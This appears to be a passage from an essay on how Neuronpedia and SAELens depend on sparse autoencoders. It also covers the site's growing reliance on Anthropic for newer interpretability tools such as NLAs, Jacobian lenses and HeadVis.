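SAELens's training code, registry and loaders all exist to handle sparse autoencoders and their close relatives. None of the seven tools needs SAELens, and Anthropic published separate libraries for NLAs and Jacobian lenses. If researchers abandoned autoencoders, SAELens would still be useful for checking old results, but there would be little reason to develop it further.

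Neuronpedia can adapt more easily because a page of examples with a label works for almost anything that activates on text. On its *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page, neurons and autoencoders share a menu that is still called "Source/SAE". The site can label and search neurons much as it does latents, and it can steer with any direction. In 2023, Lin worried that neurons might be the wrong thing to study and that the site might fail to adapt. The site moved to autoencoders the following year and now covers both.

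Some parts of the site would lose their purpose without autoencoders, including the SAEBench results and the search that ranks latents on a visitor's text. New methods also take work to add, as did the changes for OpenAI's Python model, and some cost more to run. Neuronpedia can generate an autoencoder's page once and serve it cheaply for years, but an NLA has to run a model every time someone asks for a description of new text. The site may therefore need more money for GPUs as it relies less on autoencoders.

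It may also make the site more dependent on Anthropic, which already helps pay for it. Four of the six posts that led with other methods were about work from Anthropic or its Fellows, and a fifth led with an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens. The November post on neurons and ICA was the exception.

Relying on Anthropic for new tools is a different kind of risk from relying on one method. A fault such as feature absorption can affect thousands of autoencoders at once, whereas a problem with the Jacobian lens wouldn't make HeadVis useless. Anthropic also can't easily take back what it has published, because anyone can fit a new Jacobian lens with the public code and outsiders have already trained NLAs. If the company stopped collaborating, Neuronpedia would keep its existing tools but lose its main source of new ones.

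It would also have to maintain them alone. Anthropic published the code for HeadVis as *headvis*, with a notice that it doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions. Goodfire's history shows why a separate host is useful. In a February 2026 update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its autoencoder demonstration and API. Neuronpedia still lists Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B.

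Anthropic had influenced the site before 2026. Its researchers helped popularise sparse autoencoders in 2023, and Neuronpedia's feature dashboards follow Anthropic's design. Work on autoencoders became less dependent on Anthropic once Google DeepMind, Fudan University, Alibaba and individual researchers trained their own. The newer methods have only a few outside contributors so far, most of whom have worked on small models.
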